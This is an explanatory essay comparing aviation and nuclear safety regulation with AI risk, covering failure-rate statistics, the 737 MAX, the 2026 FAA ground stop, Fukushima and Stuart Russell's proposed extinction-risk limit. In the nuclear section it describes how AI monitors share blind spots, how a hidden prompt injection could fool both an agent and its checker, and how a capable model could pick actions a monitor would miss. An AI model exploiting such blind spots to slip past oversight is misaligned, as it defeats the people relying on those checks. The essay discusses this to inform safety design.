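The 3/*n* rule for false alarms applies to flight hours too. If a dangerous failure happens at random, at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying *n* hours without seeing it is e^(−λn). The 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour would take 3 billion failure-free flight hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need 3,400 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and strictly speaking any change to the design would restart the count. All the jets in Boeing's statistics have flown a total of 1.97 billion hours since 1959, which would be too few even if they had all been the same model.

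Airbus flew its A350 for about 2,600 hours of tests before certification. If a dangerous failure never occurred in that time, the tests showed only that its rate was below about one per 870 hours, and that bound is more than a million times the limit. Test flights are still useful because they show how an aircraft handles and whether the engineers' assumptions were right.

### What certifiers check instead

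The FAA wrote in its 1988 circular that manufacturers must show compliance "primarily by analysis". Engineers list every function of a system, work out what would happen if each one failed, and use the failure rates of the parts to calculate how often each failure would occur. Parts are much easier to test than whole aircraft. Ten thousand pumps running 3,000 hours each produce 30 million hours of data in a year.

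Redundancy can make an aircraft system far more reliable than its individual parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent pumps will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can measure the first figure in a laboratory and calculate the second by multiplication, provided the pumps really are independent. The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the aircraft would survive.

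An unnoticed failure can undo most of this protection. If mechanics check the standby pump only every 1,000 hours, a failed pump will have been broken for 500 hours on average when they find it, so the standby is out of order about 0.5% of the time. The chance of losing both pumps then rises to one in 20 million per hour, 50 times the limit. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the certification rules, restricts such combinations and requires the inspections that guard against them.

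Software needs a different approach because it doesn't wear out. A programming error is present from the first day in every copy, so two computers with the same program will fail together. Having separate teams each write their own version helps less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

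Regulators therefore set stricter development rules for software whose failure would have worse effects, instead of asking for a failure probability. This follows the principle that the worse a failure's effect, the rarer it must be.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
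| Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: smaller safety margin, busier crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight extra work or discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

At level A, developers must trace the code back to written requirements, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. Someone other than the programmer has to check much of this work. Nobody has proved that meeting level A's 71 objectives produces a failure rate of one in a billion. The best evidence for the method is that software built this way has rarely caused a crash by departing from its requirements, though the requirements themselves can be wrong.

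### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed its handling when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. On each flight, MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Both times, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

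MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so better programming would not have prevented the crashes. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within about four seconds. If Boeing had rated the failure as "catastrophic", the rules would have forbidden a design in which one broken sensor could cause it. But in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 investigation by a committee of the US House of Representatives. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful, and some of the FAA officials overseeing it did not know about the change.

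The FAA missed this partly because it had left much of the checking to Boeing. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who answered reported undue pressure in this role. The company also had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX.

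Delegating safety checks to manufacturers can be reasonable. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, and manufacturers certified much of their own work throughout the decades in which accident rates fell. An employee needs little judgement to confirm that a seat bolt meets a fixed standard. I think the decision a regulator most needs to keep for itself is how dangerous a new feature is, because that takes a great deal of judgement and determines how strict all the later checks will be.

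After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash. Congress then tightened the law, and as a result the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond. According to Boeing's statistics, no other MAX had been destroyed in an accident by the end of 2025.

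### Approving machine learning

These methods work poorly for learned models. Engineers can require a landing aid to recognise runways, but they can't trace each of the millions of numbers in its neural network to a requirement, because no document specifies what those numbers should be. Testing every decision in the code also reveals little, because the code that runs a network is short and the network's behaviour depends on the numbers. A network's errors also aren't random like a pump's. It might recognise a million ordinary runways and fail every time the sun is low over fresh snow, and a second network trained on the same images might fail in the same conditions.

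Aviation regulators have kept their existing safety limits and are working out what new evidence to ask for. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguished AI models that engineers freeze before approval from models that keep learning in service. A frozen model is at least the same one the regulator examined. The agency wants to begin with uses where a mistake would do little harm and gain experience there before considering riskier ones.

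The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance the same year for AI that assists people or works alongside them. A developer must define the conditions in which the model will operate, such as the kinds of runway, weather and light. It must then show that its data cover those conditions, test the model on examples not used in training, and provide a way to detect when the aircraft has left those conditions. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on proposals for formal specifications.

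Even good test data can't show that a model's error rate is anywhere near one in a billion. If the model classifies a million independent, representative images without an error, the 3/*n* rule shows only that its error rate is below three in a million. It is more practical to design the aircraft so that the model can't cause a catastrophe alone. A simple conventional program can monitor the model's output and take over if that output would break a fixed rule, such as a minimum altitude. If the model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, the two together meet the limit only if the monitor misses no more than one in 100,000 of those errors.

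This works when engineers can express safe behaviour as a short rule. A rule for altitude is fairly easy to write, but one that separates dangerous from harmless answers to virology questions is much harder. A general-purpose model also has no narrow set of operating conditions for a developer to define and cover with data.

### Accidents and near misses

Regulators can't anticipate every problem when they certify an aircraft, so aviation also depends on learning from what goes wrong. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA and can therefore criticise the agency. The board issues recommendations but can't make rules, and US law keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages. Regroup Playbook, which suggests aviation's world body as a model for governing AI, argues that this separation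 favours prevention over blame.

An international convention obliges countries to investigate accidents and publish the results, but many don't. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as required. The rate ranged from 81% in the former Soviet republics to 19% in Africa. Africa also had the highest accident rate in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights, although a lack of money could explain both problems.

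Recommendations can take a long time to become rules. In 1999, after fatal 737 crashes that it traced to the rudder, the board asked for reliably redundant rudder controls in future airliners. In 2002, the FAA ordered airlines to replace the 737's rudder controls, but it didn't address the recommendation in its general rules until 2024.

Near misses can provide the same lessons as crashes, without the deaths. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

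The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing the lessons. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Without this protection, few pilots would volunteer that they had flown at the wrong altitude.

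But data on near misses help only if someone acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators searched existing records and found 85 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to these data but had not moved the helicopter route.

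### The ground stop of November 2026

Aviation also has fallbacks, which keep people safe when the normal system fails. The United States needed one on 13 November 2026, when a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was installing a router in the FAA's communications network. According to the Associated Press's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the new fibre-optic line had a fault and that the technician forced the installation through despite the trouble it caused.

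The router then flooded the network through a backup copper line. Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Both explanations could be correct.

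When one centre has problems, a neighbouring one normally takes over some of its traffic. That was impossible this time because the fault had affected both the primary and the backup systems, according to WFTV's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*. This was a common-cause failure, so the redundancy that protects against separate faults was of little use. As a cruder fallback, the FAA stopped departures nationwide and let aircraft already in the air land.

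All of the about 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., almost five hours after the trouble began. The disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers and contributed to over 18,000 cancellations in three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. The FAA accepted this disruption before anyone knew what was wrong with the network.

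The fallback worked because an aircraft on the ground is safe, and because pilots and controllers had standing procedures for getting it there. The FAA had also halted departures nationwide in September 2001 and January 2023. But AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* explains that some radars and radio frequencies kept working, so controllers could still follow aircraft and talk to them. Landing aircraft safely would have been much harder if all radar and radio contact had been lost.

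Some commentators blamed SMART, an AI tool for planning air traffic that the FAA had just begun to introduce. Its maker denied any connection, according to WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026). Neither the FAA nor L3Harris has named SMART as a cause.

In 2009, a technician from the same contractor, L3Harris (then named Harris), set up a router incorrectly during similar work and delayed 820 flights. After the 2026 failure the FAA switched off the function involved on about 60 similar routers and suspended further installations. On 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy requested an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network and an audit of how the FAA had supervised it.

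## How nuclear power plants limit the risk of a meltdown

A nuclear reactor stays dangerous long after its operators shut it down. It produces heat by splitting uranium atoms, and the radioactive fragments keep giving off heat after the splitting stops. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6% of the reactor's full power. A day later it is still about 0.5%, or some 15 megawatts in a large reactor. If cooling water stops flowing, the fuel can melt within hours.

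No meltdown has come close to being a global catastrophe. But engineers had to estimate the chance of a meltdown with hardly any accidents to learn from, and AI developers are in a similar position with the harms they fear most.

### Counting the ways a plant can fail

Probabilistic risk assessment calculates how often to expect accidents, based on how often faults occur and how likely safeguards are to fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first comprehensive assessment for nuclear plants in 1975. In the method described in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, engineers list the faults that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. For each fault, they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail, and multiply the probabilities along each branch.

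Suppose a fault happens once a century, and two independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred demands.

| First safeguard | Second safeguard | Outcome | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Safe | Once in 101 years |
| Fails | Works | Safe | Once in about 10,000 years |
| Fails | Fails | Accident | Once in 1 million years |

Engineers repeat this for every fault on the list and add up the accident frequencies.

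The 1-in-100 figures come from fault trees, which break a safeguard down into its parts. A cooling system might fail because its pump breaks (0.4% of the times it is needed), a valve sticks (0.3%) or it has no electricity (0.3%). Any one of these is enough to make the system fail, so its total failure probability is about 1%.

A basic risk assessment estimates only how likely the reactor core is to be damaged. Larger ones also estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm, but these estimates are less certain because they depend on factors such as wind.

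### One fault that disables several safeguards

The calculation above holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If the second safeguard fails in a tenth of the cases where the first has failed, the accident happens once in 100,000 years, ten times as often. Failures that share a cause are called common-cause failures, and the cause can be ordinary. If both cooling systems in the example use the same power supply, the second will fail in about 30% of the cases where the first has failed, and the accident will happen once in 33,000 years. A third cooling system on the same supply would barely change that rate.

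On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed disabled 12 of its 13 emergency generators. The fuel in three reactors melted. The surviving generator was air-cooled and stood on higher ground, while most of the others depended on seawater pumps for cooling. Operators used it to keep two other reactors cool, so one generator of a different design gave more protection than several extra generators that shared a design.

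AI developers face the same problem when they use AI models to monitor other models. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful action in a hundred. If their misses are independent, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past both. But similar models tend to share training data and methods, so they tend to miss the same actions. If the second monitor misses a tenth of what the first one misses, one in 1,000 gets past both.

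A monitor can also share a weakness with the system it watches. A malicious instruction hidden in a document might trick an AI agent into doing harm and also trick a similar model that reads the same document to check the agent's work. The fault and the failure of the safeguard then have the same cause, so multiplying their probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of both happening. Unlike a pump, a capable model could also try to avoid detection by choosing actions that a similar model would overlook.

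Developers can measure some of this by planting harmful actions and counting how many get past both monitors. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need to plant about 30,000 actions, with none getting past both, to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. The result would cover only the kinds of harm that the testers thought of. Adding a different kind of safeguard, such as a simple program that blocks certain commands, also helps. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), developers and researchers still make comparatively little use of established risk methods for frontier AI.

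### How much risk regulators allow

American limits mostly concern accidents at a reactor, while British ones concern the risk of death for one person.

| Limit | Per year |
|---|---|
| US benchmark for core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor |
| US benchmark for a large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor |
| UK maximum for a member of the public, from any large industrial plant | 1 in 10,000 per person |
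| UK benchmark for new nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 per person |
| UK level that is broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million per person |

The US benchmarks stand in for goals that the NRC adopted in 1986. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of fatal cancer. At the death rates of the time, those limits were about 1 in 2 million a year for accidental death and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer. These risks are hard to calculate, so the NRC usually works with the frequency of core damage and of large releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate. A plant that only just meets both benchmarks must avoid such a release in nine out of ten core-damage accidents.

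The British limits come from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) by the Health and Safety Executive, which licensed nuclear plants at the time. It distinguishes a tolerable risk, which people live with for some benefit and keep trying to reduce, from an acceptable one, which they take more or less as it is. The upper limit was about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

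Between the two bounds, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Britain's current nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that operators may reject a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. Suppose 20,000 people near a plant each have a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying because of it. Over 40 years, that means eight expected deaths, and a new cooling system that halved the risk would prevent four of them. If society values preventing a death at £2.5 million, the benefit is £10 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than five times the benefit, the operator has to install the system even if it costs £50 million.

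Critics think this makes nuclear power too expensive. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), led by the economist John Fingleton, blames an overly conservative culture. It recommends that the government, not regulators, define tolerable risk, and that the test for a measure be simply whether it is proportionate, as the law firm Burges Salmon had proposed. In March 2026 the government supported all 47 of the review's recommendations, though 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) raises the question of how much this could reduce regulators' independence. The government also promised an independent panel on how to interpret the limits, according to the UK Parliament website.

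In the example, the new test might lower the most an operator has to spend from £50 million towards £10 million. Each plant would then be slightly less safe, but the change could still save lives if cheaper nuclear power replaced coal, which kills people through air pollution.

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people a single accident could kill. An accident that killed all 10 million people in a region once in a million years would give each of them a yearly risk of only 1 in a million, which is broadly acceptable by the British standard. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore also considered the risk to society as a whole. In 1988 it judged that, across all of a country's modern reactors, one accident per 10,000 years that eventually killed some hundreds of people would be just tolerable. The limit for an accident that killed millions would presumably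 have to be much lower.

### Calculated risks and actual meltdowns

Calculations for 61 American reactors, most of them done in 2008 or later, give a rate of core damage between once in 250,000 and once in 10,000 reactor-years, with an average of about once in 20,000 (NRC). A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by the time of Fukushima and have now run for roughly 21,000.

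Three severe accidents happened in that time: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima. That is about one per 7,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,200 counting Fukushima's three melted cores separately. The table shows how surprising three accidents would be at different accident rates, assuming every reactor had the same rate throughout.

| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
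|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.1 | 35% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.05 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.1% |

The record is therefore consistent with a rate of 1 in 10,000, about the rate calculated for American plants in the mid-1990s. It fits today's average less well, and 1 in 100,000 very badly.

The NRC objects that such comparisons treat all reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl's design had no full containment building, and plants have made many improvements since 1979, so the past rate probably overstates the risk of an American reactor today. The objection is fair, although the NRC relies on these calculations and has an interest in defending them. It also acknowledges that the published uncertainty ranges, which typically span a factor of ten or more, usually leave out errors in the models and dangers nobody has thought of.

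The total adds up the accident sequences that engineers have identified, so each one they miss lowers it, though cautious assumptions elsewhere can raise it. At Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, they disabled one safety system after another to run a test. HSE accepted that such misunderstandings are too rare for a reliable estimate of their frequency at a particular plant. The Fukushima tsunami was far higher than the plant's defences. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained in an older critique that the assessments considered only the reactor core, not the used fuel stored in pools nearby.

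The calculations have been better at finding weak points. The 1975 assessment concluded, against the prevailing view, that a small leak could be more dangerous than a break in the largest pipe. Four years later, a small leak through a stuck valve started the accident at Three Mile Island. Later assessments drew attention to the danger of losing all electricity, and in 1988 the NRC required American plants to be able to withstand such a loss for a set time. The same kind of accident destroyed the reactors at Fukushima, though the blackout there lasted for days.

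For new designs, the calculated frequencies run from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 25 million. Like the one-in-a-billion limit for airliners, these frequencies are too low to confirm from operating experience. Confirming even the 1-in-500,000 figure would take 1.5 million reactor-years without an accident, or about 3,400 years with today's 440 or so reactors.

### Defence in depth

Because the calculations are uncertain, regulators also insist on defence in depth, several protective layers arranged so that one failure does not cause an accident. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* lists multiple barriers, safety systems, trained staff and regular testing. The first barrier is the fuel, a ceramic that traps most of the radioactive material. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a thick steel vessel holds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Evacuation plans protect people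 if all of these fail.

About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment building held and very little radioactive material escaped. Chernobyl's reactor exploded and had no comparable containment building, so radioactive material spread across Europe. At Fukushima the containment leaked, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

A single event can also defeat defence in depth by disabling several layers of protection at once. The Fukushima tsunami knocked out the pumps, the instruments operators needed to monitor the plant, and many of the roads helpers needed to reach it. HSE worried most about human actions that affect several protective systems at once. British reactors therefore shut down automatically if anyone tries to run them outside safe limits, and operators cannot easily override this.

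### Inspectors from other plants

The accident at Three Mile Island turned the public and politicians against every American nuclear company. By the end of 1979 the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years, observe people at work for a week or two and rate the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the heads of the other companies, so a chief executive with a poorly rated plant has to face other chief executives who know about it.

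Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner's board, and the company's chairman and president both left. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only about a centimetre of lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage during their visits.

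American plants became much more reliable. They produced under 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and over 90% in recent years. It's impossible to say how much of this INPO achieved, since the NRC tightened its rules over the same period.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies, like nuclear companies, would all suffer from a serious accident at any one of them, and that they could learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself. The comparison is reasonable with regard to reputation. But American power companies mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing each other their methods, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

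### Making owners pay for each other's accidents

US law requires the owners of large reactors to carry $500 million of private insurance per site against harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other plants.

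That reason is fairly weak. The NRC put the chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States at about 0.5% a year. Even if every such accident used up the whole fund, the expected cost would be only about $830,000 per reactor per year. Owners have more to fear from an accident at their own plant, since cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. INPO's ratings also give owners a more direct incentive, because the industry's property insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

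The fund is also too small for the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, and the American fund would cover less than a tenth of that. Owners are not liable for the rest, so Congress would have to decide who pays. This cap on liability helped persuade companies to build reactors, but it means they don't bear the full cost of the risk.

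### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways operators can't foresee or quickly understand, and tightly coupled, meaning that each failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Small faults in such a system will sometimes combine to cause a disaster, and extra safeguards may make it even more complex. For example, engineers added a metal plate to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit late in its design as a safety measure. In 1966, the plate came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

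In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants to learn why some organisations run dangerous systems with so few accidents. They found that people in these high-reliability organisations train constantly, report their own mistakes and expect things to go wrong. In an emergency, the person who knows most takes charge, whatever their rank, and on a carrier even the most junior sailor can stop a landing.

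Both lines of research have weaknesses. Perrow's theory explains why accidents happen but not how often, so it is hard to prove wrong. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, and some of these may have been lucky. Carrier crews also land aircraft every day and learn from each landing, whereas reactor operators can practise for a meltdown only in a simulator. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found so many near misses that he sided mostly with Perrow.

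The two theories are partly compatible. If each of 440 reactors has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a core-damage accident per year, there will be one about every 23 years on average. Accidents are inevitable in the long run, as Perrow said, but good organisations can make them much rarer. How rare they need to be depends on how much damage they do. A society can recover from a Chernobyl every few decades, but an accident that killed many millions of people would be unacceptable at that rate.

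Engineers can also make a system less tightly coupled. The automatic systems in modern British reactors need no human help for the first half hour after a shutdown, which gives operators time to think. At Three Mile Island, operators made hurried decisions based on a wrong diagnosis. AI agents can take many actions in a few seconds. Developers could impose a delay before any action that people can't undo, though the agents would lose some of the speed that makes them useful.

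## How much risk from AI would be acceptable

Barriers, delays and independent safeguards make a technology safer, but somebody still has to decide when it is safe enough. Regulators have set a tolerable level of risk for airliners and nuclear plants, but society has not agreed on one for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the lack of an agreed level lets developers claim to be safe by standards nobody can check. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has made the most explicit proposal for a limit.

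### Russell's limit

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell told Whitworth that if a one-in-10-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year is acceptable, then the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

He reached a similar limit by different reasoning in December 2025, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said AI should pose no more risk than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept about 1 in 100 million per year.

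His other figures vary. In Munich in January 2026 he used a one-in-a-million meltdown and said that AI misses the limit by a factor of 10 million, as Koch, in *Germansplaining*, reports. That factor is too high, because it divides a total chance of extinction of one in ten by a limit for a single year. A fair comparison needs the same period on both sides. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance is

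1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1% per year

which is about a million times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million.

The risk may not be spread evenly over time. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) points out that some risks come from a one-time event, such as the invention of a new kind of AI, and have no natural yearly rate. This makes little difference over the decade in question, since Russell's limit allows a total risk of 1 in 10 million over ten years, and 10% is a million times that. If the danger then passed for good, the 10% risk would be 100,000 times the limit for a whole century.

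With eight billion people alive, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million means an average of 80 deaths a year, fewer than died in airline accidents in 2025. A yearly risk of 1% means an average of 80 million deaths a year, more than now occur from all causes.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nuclear regulators are less strict than Russell suggests. He said in New Delhi in February 2026 that European plants must keep the risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). But *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives the American requirement for reactor designs as less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years. Some new designs have calculated frequencies near Russell's figure, but that is the engineers' goal, and regulators accept higher frequencies. If we start from 1 in 10,000 and require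 extinction to be 10 to 100 times rarer, as Russell does, the limit becomes 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. A 1% yearly risk would be 1,000 to 10,000 times too high.

But his next step is too lenient, because extinction is much more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown. An international group of experts estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Extinction would kill two million times as many, so a limit in proportion to deaths would be 1 in 20 billion a year, even starting from the American figure. Most meltdowns do far less harm than Chernobyl, so basing the limit on a typical one would make it stricter still.

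I find a comparison with Britain's limits on individual risk more convincing, because it doesn't require anyone to decide how many meltdowns would be as bad as an extinction. If AI has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone, each person's risk is 100 times the British maximum of 1 in 10,000. Russell's limit is 100 times lower than the level Britain considers broadly acceptable, but regulators have good reason to be stricter about accidents that kill many people at once.

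How much risk people accept also depends on consent. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from risks others impose on them. The risk of an AI catastrophe is of the imposed kind, because people can't avoid it by not using AI.

The main difficulty with Russell's limit is showing that a system meets it. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming a risk of 1 in 100 million per year from experience would take 300 million years. A developer would have to argue from the system's design instead, and Russell says nobody knows how today's systems work. In practice, his limit would ban any system that might be able to cause extinction until someone invents a better way to build one. He seems content with that, and in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he calls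 for companies to be stopped from going further until they have demonstrated the necessary safety properties. He thinks safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is possible, but not by the path companies are following.

### What are estimates of doom worth?

Russell also argues that AI's actual risk is far above the limit, relying on what AI researchers and company heads say. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects some of their estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%, Musk about 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, 10% to 20%. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, calls any number a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

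These people are estimating different things. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. The largest survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in one question, and worded the question differently for different groups of participants. The median answer was 5% when the question was about future AI advances in general, and 10% when it was only about humans being unable to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. If the participants had well-founded probabilities in mind, their answers would not depend so much on the wording.

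*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI lack the justification that policy needs. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but past technological revolutions and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Russell partly agrees. When lawyers asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk, he said he couldn't say where the widely quoted figures come from.

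To show how much his conclusion depends on them, the table compares three very different estimates with a limit of 1 in 100 million per year. The last two come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), and I assumed that LeCun's covers the period to 2100.

| Estimate | Total chance | Per year | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, within ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% | Over 1,000,000 |
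| Metaculus forecasters, AI's share of extinction risk by 2100 | About 3% | 0.04% | About 40,000 |
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | Under 0.00014% | Under 140 |

Meeting the limit would require the total chance by 2100 to be below about 1 in 1.3 million. Of the three, only LeCun could believe the chance is that low, and his stated figure isn't enough to establish that. The forecasters' much lower estimate would still be about four times Britain's maximum for individual risk.

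The experts' estimates are good enough to support Russell's weaker claim, that nothing these experts say gives any reason to believe the risk is near 1 in 100 million, but they are too poor to show that AI is exactly a million times too dangerous. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people inside AI companies may say 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Regulators would not let a new airliner carry passengers if its maker were this uncertain whether it would crash.

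The estimates also cover the future of AI as a whole, often on the assumption that safety research does not improve much. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", meaning better methods for making AI do what people intend. A regulator judging one particular model can't determine its risk from such a forecast.

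Some people suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Russell replies that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was warning of extinction before OpenAI existed, when he had nothing to gain from it, and that more than 1,000 researchers at the leading companies have signed a letter with a similar warning. In Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell explains why they carry on working anyway as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that stopped alone would lose its investors while its rivals continued. Carrying on is therefore only weak evidence that they don't mean what they say. I think a more likely bias comes from who chooses to work in AI safety. People who think AI could end the world are more likely to take those jobs, so a poll of safety researchers will tend to give high estimates of the risk even if everyone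 is sincere.

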